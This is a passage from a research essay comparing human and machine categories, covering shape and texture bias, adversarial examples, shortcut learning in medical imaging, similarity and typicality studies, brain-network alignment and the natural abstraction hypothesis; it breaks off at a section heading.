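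A single ratio of shape to texture hides how often networks get neither right. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five leading networks on computer-generated objects that combined the outline of one thing with the texture of another. The networks named the shape correctly in 35 per cent of trials, the texture in 27 per cent, and neither in over a third. By the formula above, their shape bias is about 56 per cent. People told to go by shape were right 87 per cent of the time, and those told to go by texture were right 56 per cent of the time. The tasks were not identical, but people did better on each cue than the networks did, and their score on shape alone exceeded the networks' combined 62 per cent for both cues.

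*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) directly measures whether networks can use the arrangement of parts, rather than pitting one cue against another. Each test pair consists of two images made from the same pieces, arranged to show different kinds of object. A network that only tallies the pieces cannot classify both correctly. Scores varied widely across 86 models, and the best came from newer models trained either without labels or with text. Weakness at using arrangement is therefore common but not universal. Most networks can identify ordinary photographs from local detail, and many have never had to learn anything else. This is now a more accurate summary than "networks see texture, people see shape".

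### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks also respond to patterns too faint for people to notice. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a network misclassify it, even though the image looks the same to a person. Such an image is called an adversarial example. An attacker can make one by keeping the network's weights fixed and using the training calculation to nudge each pixel in whichever direction raises the score for the wrong class.

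Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. An attacker could shift every number by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, always in the direction that moves the score towards a wrong answer. The score would then change by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, which could easily be enough to change the classifier's answer.

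This arithmetic explains how a network can be so sensitive, but not why training would give it weights that respond to such patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the patterns help to predict the label. In the two-class case, they code the label *y* as +1 or −1, and a feature *f* is any rule that turns an image *x* into a number. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, so that the number tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) stays positive even when an attacker chooses the small change δ that lowers the product most for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is "non-robust", meaning that it helps to predict the label on unaltered images, but small changes to them can remove or reverse its correlation with the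 label.

To show that such features exist, they built a training set whose labels look random to people. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, such as "ship" for a photograph of a dog. They adjusted the pixels very slightly until the network classified the dog as a ship, and then labelled the picture "ship".

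They then trained a new network from scratch on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The visible content of the training pictures had almost no connection with their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of ships.

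In a second, stricter version of the experiment, the researchers gave each picture the label of the next class on the list, so that every picture of a dog, for example, was labelled "frog". The visible content now predicted the training label but gave the wrong answer in the test. A network that learned to recognise visible dogs would call real dogs frogs and score below chance. The new network scored 43.7 per cent, so the faint patterns had outweighed the visible content. This version is also more convincing because Gabriel Goh, in a published discussion of the paper, found that some robust features had leaked into the random-label set but found no such leak in the shifted one.

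These faint patterns are shortcuts, since nobody meant them to be part of "ship". They still work on new photographs of the same kind, unlike the clouds in the tank story, which stopped predicting tanks as soon as the weather changed. Using the patterns therefore improves a network's score on an ordinary test, and the only way to find out how much the network depends on them is to alter them deliberately.

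Later work has narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing useful about real photographs. So some adversarial changes exploit informative patterns, while others exploit quirks of a particular network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks that learn in ways other than predicting labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. This doesn't overturn the central experiment, but it suggests that the patterns are useful partly because the task is to predict labels, and that they aren't something essential to ships that people fail to notice.

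### Which hospital took the X-ray?

In medicine, a classifier's choice of cue can decide whether a patient gets treatment, and it is not always obvious which cues are illegitimate. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the colour datasets they tested. Relying on colour is not necessarily a fault, since doctors also use it to judge skin lesions and stained tissue. The same architecture trained on aerial and satellite images relied heavily on texture, which is a sensible way to recognise a field.

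Classifiers can also detect which hospital an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied some 158,000 chest X-rays from three American institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). A network identified which of the two largest sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Maps of influential image regions highlighted, among other areas, the corners, where technicians put metal tokens to mark the patient's left or right side.

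An X-ray's source helped predict its pneumonia label, because 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, had that label, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking the combined X-rays by source alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

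Differences in Indiana's patients or equipment could have caused that drop even if the network had not used the hospital as a cue, so the team also varied the training data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the network did better on new X-rays from those two sources but no better on X-rays from Indiana, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise the source.

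*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one set of sources and X-rays of other patients from another. The networks did extremely well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. They relied on text markers and patients' positioning, along with some real signs of disease.

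Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. No one expects a knee X-ray to show whether someone likes beans. The networks were probably combining weak traces of the patient's sex, age, race and clinic, which correlate with diet. A similar result for a more plausible target might have been mistaken for a medical discovery.

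### Reading recorded race from a scan

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. On chest X-rays the networks reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, though there is no known way for doctors to do this. When the researchers looked for the cue, they found that body mass index and the distribution of diseases predicted race far less well than the networks did, and that the networks still did well after filtering removed much of the detail from the images.

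Networks that predict race from chest x-rays may rely partly on how hospitals take and process the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, found that technical settings affected networks' race predictions in two widely used collections. Adjusting for differences in these settings, without using information about race, also reduced a known tendency of disease models to miss illness more often in some groups.

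Gichoya's networks predicted race because the researchers trained them to, so the results don't show that a network trained to diagnose pneumonia also uses race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that predicting race from a disease model's internal numbers does not by itself show that its diagnoses depend on race. They also found that some of the apparent differences in error rates between groups disappeared once they corrected for age and for how common each disease was in the test set.

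Newer medical models still raise this concern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that learn from X-rays and doctors' written reports instead of a fixed list of disease labels. Across five collections from several countries, the models missed disease more often in groups such as women and Black patients, most of all in Black women, and the gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. The models' internal representations also contained a good deal of demographic information. The unequal errors were measured directly and matter to patients whatever their cause, but the evidence that the models use race as a cue is weaker, because poorer reports or fewer examples for some patients could produce the same errors.

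### When the label measures cost instead of need

In all these cases, the labels were at least meant to record the intended category, so a hospital could hope to get a better pneumonia detector by cleaning its images and collecting them from more places. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that such measures would not have fixed. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to find the patients who most needed extra care, such as additional nursing support and quicker appointments, but the developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

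Cost is an imperfect stand-in for illness because sick people generally need expensive treatment but don't always get it. Among equally sick patients at the hospital in the study, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients. The researchers attribute the gap to factors such as difficulty reaching care and mistrust of doctors. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, even though its inputs did not include race.

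Patients whose scores were in the top three per cent automatically became candidates for the extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that if the program had treated equally sick patients alike, the share of automatic candidates who were Black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The program worked well as a predictor of its labels, which were patients' healthcare costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. Suppose two patients are equally sick, but one will receive $10,000 worth of care and the other $8,200 because she can't easily get to a clinic. A perfect predictor of cost would always rank the first patient above the second. More data, a larger network and the removal of every scanner mark would all bring the learned category closer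 to the labelled one, but the second patient would still rank lower.

The researchers trained new predictors on the same patient records and confirmed that the choice of label mattered. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The number of conditions measures need better than cost does, but still imperfectly, since a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

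## How closely do machine categories match human ones?

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the hospital program against a separate measure of illness. Everyday categories such as "bird" or "furniture" have no separate measure, and designers usually want the category that people already use. Researchers therefore compare which of three objects machines and people pick as the odd one out, which members of a category they treat as typical, and which categories they confuse. Researchers also test how well a network's internal numbers predict brain activity. A system can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

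### Picking the odd one out

In an odd-one-out trial, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. THINGS, the standard collection of human choices, contains 4.7 million choices made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). These cover less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible trios.

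To summarise these choices, researchers give each object a list of non-negative weights, one for each dimension, most of them close to zero. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights on each dimension. Suppose there are only three dimensions: food, drink and furniture. A tomato has the weights (1, 0, 0), milk and wine both have (1, 1, 0), and a table has (0, 0, 1). Among the tomato, milk and table, the tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and the other pairs have 0, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs have 1, so the tomato is the odd one out. In practice, a program adjusts the weights until they predict the choices as well as possible, and people then name each dimension after looking at the objects that score highest on it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human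 Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind human choices, among them "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "white" and "long or thin".

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million trios, they found the two photographs with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's choice. The network's choices yielded 70 dimensions and the human choices 68.

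Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, such as food, technology and roundness. Two raters judged whether each dimension concerned meaning or appearance. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, while many more of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same tendency, and a check that used a text model instead of the raters produced the same result. A network can therefore group a lime with a lettuce, as a person might, but largely because both are green.

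How closely a network's categories match human ones seems to depend more on its training than on its size. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the scale and architecture of vision models had essentially no effect on how well they matched human similarity judgements, whereas the training data and task had a much larger effect. The models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A crown and a throne are alike mostly because of their social meaning, and training a network only to tell crowns from other objects does little to teach it that similarity.

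One would then expect models that learn from language to do better, and Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, report that they do quite well. Their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from the models and used them to derive 66 dimensions. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model that also takes in images. The dimensions were easy to interpret, and the models' representations agreed strongly with activity in human brain regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models matched people's choices better than the others did.

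The number 66 is not in itself evidence of likeness. The count depends on the method, since Mahner's team got 68 dimensions from human choices where other researchers got 66. VGG-16 also had about as many dimensions as people, but weighted appearance far more. The recognisable meanings of the models' dimensions are better evidence, though they can also mislead. Mahner and colleagues found that VGG-16's dimensions passed several tests of whether they meant what their labels suggested, but direct comparison with the human dimensions still revealed substantial differences.

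No model can predict human choices perfectly, because people disagree with each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the highest achievable accuracy at about 68 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The language model in that study, LLaMA3-70B, scored below that maximum and diverged from people on dimensions that depend on vision. Xu, Peng and colleagues found a similar gap across about 4,442 concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Models trained only on text matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory or motor features.

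High agreement on this task shows that two systems group ordinary objects in much the same way, which is an achievement for a model that has never handled any of them. The task doesn't show why they agree, since a model might pair milk with wine because people drink both or because both come in bottles. It also doesn't test where a category ends, so a model could match every human choice among familiar objects and still count a toy gun as a weapon.

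### Typical birds and atypical ones

Typicality ratings measure how good an example of its category people consider each item to be, such as a chair as furniture or a robin as a bird. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised ratings from three psychological studies from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these ratings with the embeddings of more than 40 language models, the largest of which had 72 billion weights.

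They first tested whether the models keep the categories apart. They used the *k*-means algorithm to sort each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, placing each item in the cluster with the nearest centre. They measured the match by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 when two groupings agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they are identical. The average AMI was about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, while most current language models are decoders, which learn to predict the next word.

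These scores are well above chance, but they slightly overstate the match with human categories because the team used those categories to choose the best layer. The figure for static embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each word before it processes any context, is harder to trust. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but the appendix's table of individual models has no value above 0.3 and many below 0.05.

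The second test compared each item's embedding with that of its category name. If a model's distances followed human typicality, "robin" would be closer than "penguin" to "bird". The team used a rank correlation to compare the model's order of items with the human order. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the correlations for static embeddings.

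| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (2013) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most decoders scored below 0.2, and the layers that separated the categories best were usually worse at typicality. In BERT-large's best layer for clustering, the three correlations fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. The models that matched human judgments most closely were Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single fixed vector, and CLIP's text encoder, which processes captions.

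### Do language models compress more than people do?

Shani and colleagues explain this pattern by a difference in strategy: language models compress their categories aggressively, and people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them to reason flexibly. To measure this, they score a grouping of *N* items into clusters by

*L* = complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity is log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of items in each cluster. It is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. A low *L* means a grouping is simple and tight. The team set β to 1.

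A model might represent four animals by a single number, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 3 and the seal at 4. This puts the flying animals at one end and the swimming ones at the other. Grouping them into two clusters of two gives a complexity of 2 − ¼(2 + 2) = 1 bit.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Flyers and swimmers | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
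| Birds and mammals | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The human categories, birds and mammals, score worst. In the study, human categories also scored worse than the models' clusters at every number of clusters tested.

The example also shows why this is weak evidence about human thought. Typicality ratings don't include coordinates, so the distances in the formula come from a model's embeddings. *k*-means chooses clusters to make those same distances small, which gives it an advantage over human categories. If the model had arranged the animals by anatomy, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 3 and the seal at 4, birds and mammals would score 1.25 and flyers and swimmers 3.25. The result shows that people don't group things by distance in these embeddings, but it can't show that people store their categories less efficiently, because it doesn't measure how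 people store them.

The balance also depends on units. If every distance in the first arrangement were ten times smaller, the best grouping would put all four animals in one cluster, even though their relative distances would be the same. Across 13 models, the team found no significant correlation between *L* and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a better score doesn't seem to make a model more or less capable. They describe their measures as one lens among many, which is a fairer summary than the paper's claim that the results reveal "fundamental differences between artificial and natural intelligence".

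### Is a single word a fair test?

The typicality result doesn't depend on the compression formula, but it compares two different kinds of measurement. In the original experiments, people answered a question, whereas the researchers measured the distance between a model's representations of two words. A model could encode typicality in a few directions that an overall distance mostly misses, or compute it only when a question requires it.

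Decoders are at a particular disadvantage because the team took contextual embeddings from sentences such as "This is a robin." A decoder reads from left to right, so its embedding of "robin" serves mainly to predict what comes next, and the sentence doesn't require comparing robins with other birds. The team tried eight sentence frames on eight models and found the results stable, but the checks they show in detail concern the clusters.

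Language models may also be at a disadvantage because they split many words into pieces. The Llama models split the items in this study into about 2.2 pieces each, and the team averaged the pieces' vectors. Word2Vec doesn't split words, which may be part of why it did better. Splitting can't be the whole reason, since BERT and Gemma both used 1.65 pieces per item and the Gemma models still had lower correlations than BERT-large in all three sets of ratings.

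Asking the models for ratings, as the psychologists asked people, would be simpler. It would also allow tests of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which Shani and colleagues had to leave out because they needed access to embeddings. Until someone compares the two methods on the same models, the study supports only the claim that distances between words inside these models match human typicality poorly, which is narrower than the claim Shani and colleagues make. This is compatible with the human-like choices that Du and colleagues collected, because a model's choices can draw on everything it computes.

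### Which mistakes do people and networks make?

Two systems can be right equally often and still make different mistakes. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, studied the direction of mistakes, such as whether a system calls dogs cats more often than it calls cats dogs. They used about 83,000 human trials and the answers of several convolutional networks to the same kinds of picture. The pictures came from 16 everyday classes and were distorted in twelve ways, including added noise, lower contrast and rotation.

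If a system labels 10 per cent of dogs as cats and 4 per cent of cats as dogs, the asymmetry for that pair is 0.06. Across the 120 pairs formed by sixteen classes, the team measured breadth, the share of pairs with any asymmetry, and strength, the average asymmetry among those pairs. People had a breadth of 0.712 and a strength of 0.042, while the networks had 0.535 and 0.141. People's asymmetries were small and spread over many pairs, whereas the networks' wrong answers tended to fall into a few classes. The standard networks were about as accurate as people, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

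Breadth is the less convincing of the two measures because the threshold for counting a pair as asymmetric was almost zero. If the human trials were spread evenly, there were only about 64 per class in each condition, so one accidental response can make a pair asymmetric. Such errors would raise the human breadth score and lower the human strength score. But the main difference between people and networks doesn't depend on the threshold. Multiplying breadth by strength gives a rough average over all pairs, including symmetric ones, of about 0.03 for people and 0.075 for the networks.

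Training on distorted images removed the networks' excess asymmetry but did not reproduce the human pattern. Networks trained on a single distortion or on a mixture of noises were about as asymmetric overall as people, and more accurate. The strength of their asymmetry fell to 0.030 and 0.025, respectively, below the human figure, but its breadth was still only 0.503 and 0.583. Fifteen newer vision models, including some trained with few or no labels, were all more asymmetric overall than people.

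If two systems mix up the same pairs of categories, that would be good evidence that those categories are similar for both systems, and it is a stricter test than matching accuracy. It would not show which cue makes two categories similar. Comparing mistakes is also of little use for clear pictures, because a good classifier makes too few mistakes on them.

### Can brains predict networks?

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show both the same pictures. For each recorded site in the brain, they look for a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that predicts how strongly the site responds, and test it on new pictures. According to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, Yamins and colleagues accounted for more than 54 per cent of the variation in macaques' responses this way. Results like theirs gave image networks a reputation as brain-like.

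This method can overstate how closely a network matches the neurons, because a weighted sum can ignore most of the network. Suppose a network computes 100 numbers, of which 10 track what the neurons track and 90 track something else. The sum can give those 90 a weight of zero and still predict the neurons perfectly. If researchers instead try to predict the network's numbers from the neurons, they will succeed for only 10 of them.

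Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada ran this reverse test in a study published by *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026), they recorded from 288 sites in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, while the animals told apart ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and chairs. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Kar as saying that the networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' internal features less well.

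Sparse or noisy recordings might have produced the same asymmetry, but each monkey's neurons predicted the other's. This is good evidence against that explanation, although the missing features could still exist in parts of the brain that nobody recorded. Exame also reports that enlarging a network, or optimising it for a single task, improved the usual prediction and made the reverse one worse. The extra features may matter for behaviour, because the parts of the networks that corresponded to neurons better predicted how people and monkeys performed on the same tasks.

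Training can narrow the gap between how well networks predict neurons and how well neurons predict networks. In *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained networks without labels and added a penalty that concentrated the variation in their internal numbers into fewer dimensions. The share of this variation that neurons could predict rose from 12 to 29 per cent. The networks became worse at predicting neurons, a loss that the paper calls modest but that appears substantial from its own figures. The paper's combined score is 2*FR*/(*F* + *R*), where *F* measures how well networks predict neurons and *R* measures the reverse. This score rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. If these figures describe the same groups of networks, *F* must have dropped from more than 40 per cent to about 33.

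Even a high score for predicting the brain from a network is limited evidence about the network's categories. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way to change a network's internal numbers without changing the function it computes. This raised one network's score on a standard test of brain prediction from 0.618 to 0.719. On pictures and recording sites not used in the adjustment, the score changed by 0.039. The network still sorted pictures exactly as before, so its learned categories had not changed. Conversely, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that networks that predict the brain equally well can respond very differently to small changes in an image, and that networks trained to resist such changes were more like the brain in this respect.

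Networks also still match human brains less closely than human brains match one another. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) used brain scans of people looking at pictures and tested whether a network's embedding of a picture could be used to pick out the matching scan from 515 candidates. The first choice was right 51 per cent of the time at best, compared with 82 per cent using another person's scan. The gap does not seem to be closing by itself. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found on three benchmarks that the match between networks and primate vision has levelled off, and in some cases worsened, as networks have reached or passed human accuracy.

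### Which forms of divergence does this evidence show?

Of the four forms of divergence listed in the first section, merging has the most direct support, which comes from image networks. When pictures are poor, these networks tend more strongly than people to put several classes of them into one. Many of the networks' internal features also have no known counterpart in recorded neurons, which suggests that they may draw distinctions people don't. This evidence is weak on its own, but it fits the earlier finding that networks use patterns too faint for people to see.

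The best-documented difference between language models' categories and human ones is in typicality, though researchers have so far documented it only in the distances between words inside open models. Models trained only on text also seem to miss some of what people know through the senses, so they may merge things that people would tell apart by touch or smell. Multimodal models match people more closely on everyday objects, but the main evidence comes from an old model, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and today's models may not have the same strengths and gaps. Google DeepMind (2025) has since tried to bring vision models closer to human similarity judgements, as a later section discusses.

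Differences in where people and machines draw category boundaries matter most for Yudkowsky's argument. Odd-one-out choices and typicality ratings test this form of divergence least, because they mostly concern familiar objects.

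## Do different learning systems converge on the same categories?

The gap between machine and human categories would matter less if it tended to close by itself. Some researchers expect this because they think the world has a structure that any capable learner will discover, whatever its design. If they are right, it was no accident that Turner's language model classified the molecular smiley faces correctly.

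### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out this idea in 2021 as the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary that drops most of the detail about a system and keeps what matters elsewhere. To work out how much a tank of hot gas will warm a room, an engineer needs to know the amount of gas and its temperature, but not the position of every molecule. The hypothesis combines three claims:

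- Most physical systems have such summaries. The information about a system that affects things far away is tiny compared with a full description of it.
- Many different kinds of learner come to use roughly the same summaries.
- These are the summaries people use in everyday thought and language, such as "tree" or "temperature".

Each claim could be true without the next. Compact summaries of the world might exist, but learners with different needs might use different ones. Machines might also converge on summaries that people don't use. Designers need the third claim to be true, and even then it helps them only where the intended category is an everyday one.

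### When can two learners translate each other's concepts?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee one learner's concepts can be translated into another's. Wentworth and Lorell start from the problem, made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal workings. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does, as a doctor uses "flu" to explain a fever and a cough. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same things and divide them into the same parts, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

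- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, the parts give no further information about each other, so P(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × … × P(*X*ₙ | Λ).
- Redundancy: leaving out any one part loses no information about Λ, so P(Λ | all the parts) = P(Λ | all the parts except *X*ⱼ) for every *j*.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. An observer can determine the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, they learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in a distant one.

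According to the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, she can recover it from any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. The reason is easiest to see with two parts. Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so both parts carry the information in it. Bob's latent must contain that information too, because mediation requires it to account for everything the parts have in common. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent can be recovered from the other.

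Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might memorise every part except one instead of summarising them. His memory would count as a latent that satisfies mediation, since only one part is left uncertain. The guarantee therefore requires Alice's latent to be recoverable from Bob's memory whichever part he leaves out, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the parts. A person who projects "green" and a person who projects "grue" expect different colours in newly found emeralds, so the theorem does not cover them. It also does not cover a radiologist and a network that detects pneumonia by recognising the hospital, because their predictions will differ for patients at other hospitals. The theorem therefore solves a version of Quine's problem but not Goodman's. It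 also assumes that each learner's latent fully explains how the parts are related and that the two latents are connected only through the observations. Some systems have no natural latent.

### One coin, two flips or a thousand

A coin of unknown bias shows how a latent can come closer to being natural with more observations. Each flip is a part, and the latent is the bias, the probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Mediation holds exactly, because someone who knows the bias can't predict the next flip any better by looking at earlier ones. Redundancy depends on the number of flips.

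After a single head, the best estimate of the bias is 2/3. A second flip moves it to 3/4 if it lands heads and to 1/2 if it lands tails, so losing that flip changes the estimate substantially. Two flips carry 0.48 bits of information about the bias, and losing one removes 0.20 bits. With 1,000 flips, of which 600 are heads, the estimate is 0.5998. Without one of the heads it would be 0.5994, and without one of the tails 0.6004. The 1,000 flips carry about 4.4 bits about the bias, and losing one removes about 0.0007 bits. The bias is therefore nearly a natural latent over 1,000 single flips, but far from one over two.

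How near it is also depends on how the flips are divided. The theorem's error bound grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest, for the similar case of a biased die, treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two parts. But dropping half of a long series loses about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the series is, because the full series always gives a sharper estimate than half of it. Estimates from the two halves match closely when rounded but differ in the later decimal places.

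A coarser summary does better on redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Alice and Bob each flip the same coin 1,000 times and note whether heads or tails came up more often. On average, Bob's flips leave only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer. If each had flipped the coin once, 0.92 bits would remain, close to the 1 bit of a fair toss. For the 1,000 flips, the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's exact bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer. Someone who thinks in exact biases can therefore understand someone who thinks only that "this coin favours heads", but not the reverse, because "favours heads" could mean a bias of 0.6 or 0.9.

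### From coins to dogs

The same idea applies to a category such as "dog" if each dog is treated as a coin flip and the general facts about dogs as the coin's bias. Any large sample of dogs reveals those facts, and someone who knows them can learn little about one dog from another, unrelated dog. A learner doesn't have to know which animals are dogs before studying them, because clustering algorithms can find the groups and their typical features together. They start with a guess at the groups, work out the typical features of each, move every item to the group it fits best, and repeat until nothing changes. This procedure usually leaves only a few possible answers.

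Someone or something must still choose which features the algorithm measures, and in the sixteen-picture example that choice determined whether "tank" was among the candidates at all. The theorem also does not guarantee that two learners will draw the same boundary around a category, only that their general facts can be translated. They can agree perfectly about what dogs are generally like and still disagree about whether a particular wolf hybrid is a dog.

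### Do pictures and captions have the same neighbours?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will learn to represent the world that produced them.

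To compare a vision model with a language model, the team used pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the *k* other pairs whose pictures had the nearest embeddings in the vision model, and the *k* whose captions had the nearest embeddings in the language model. They then counted the pairs that appeared in both sets. The score is this count divided by *k*, averaged over all pairs. It ranges from 0, when no neighbours are shared, to 1, when all of them are.

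The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also resembled each other more than the weak ones did. The paper offers three reasons to expect this. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer internal arrangements work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best arrangement. Networks are also biased towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. An important limitation the paper mentions is that learners with different senses may never have all the same information, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

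Wentworth and Lorell cited this work in 2025 as evidence that modern networks largely converge. They also pointed to engineers' success in merging separately trained networks, and to children's ability to learn a new word from a handful of examples, which requires them to already have a short list of possible meanings. Four studies have since re-examined the neighbour evidence, which now looks weaker.

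### How much similarity would chance produce?

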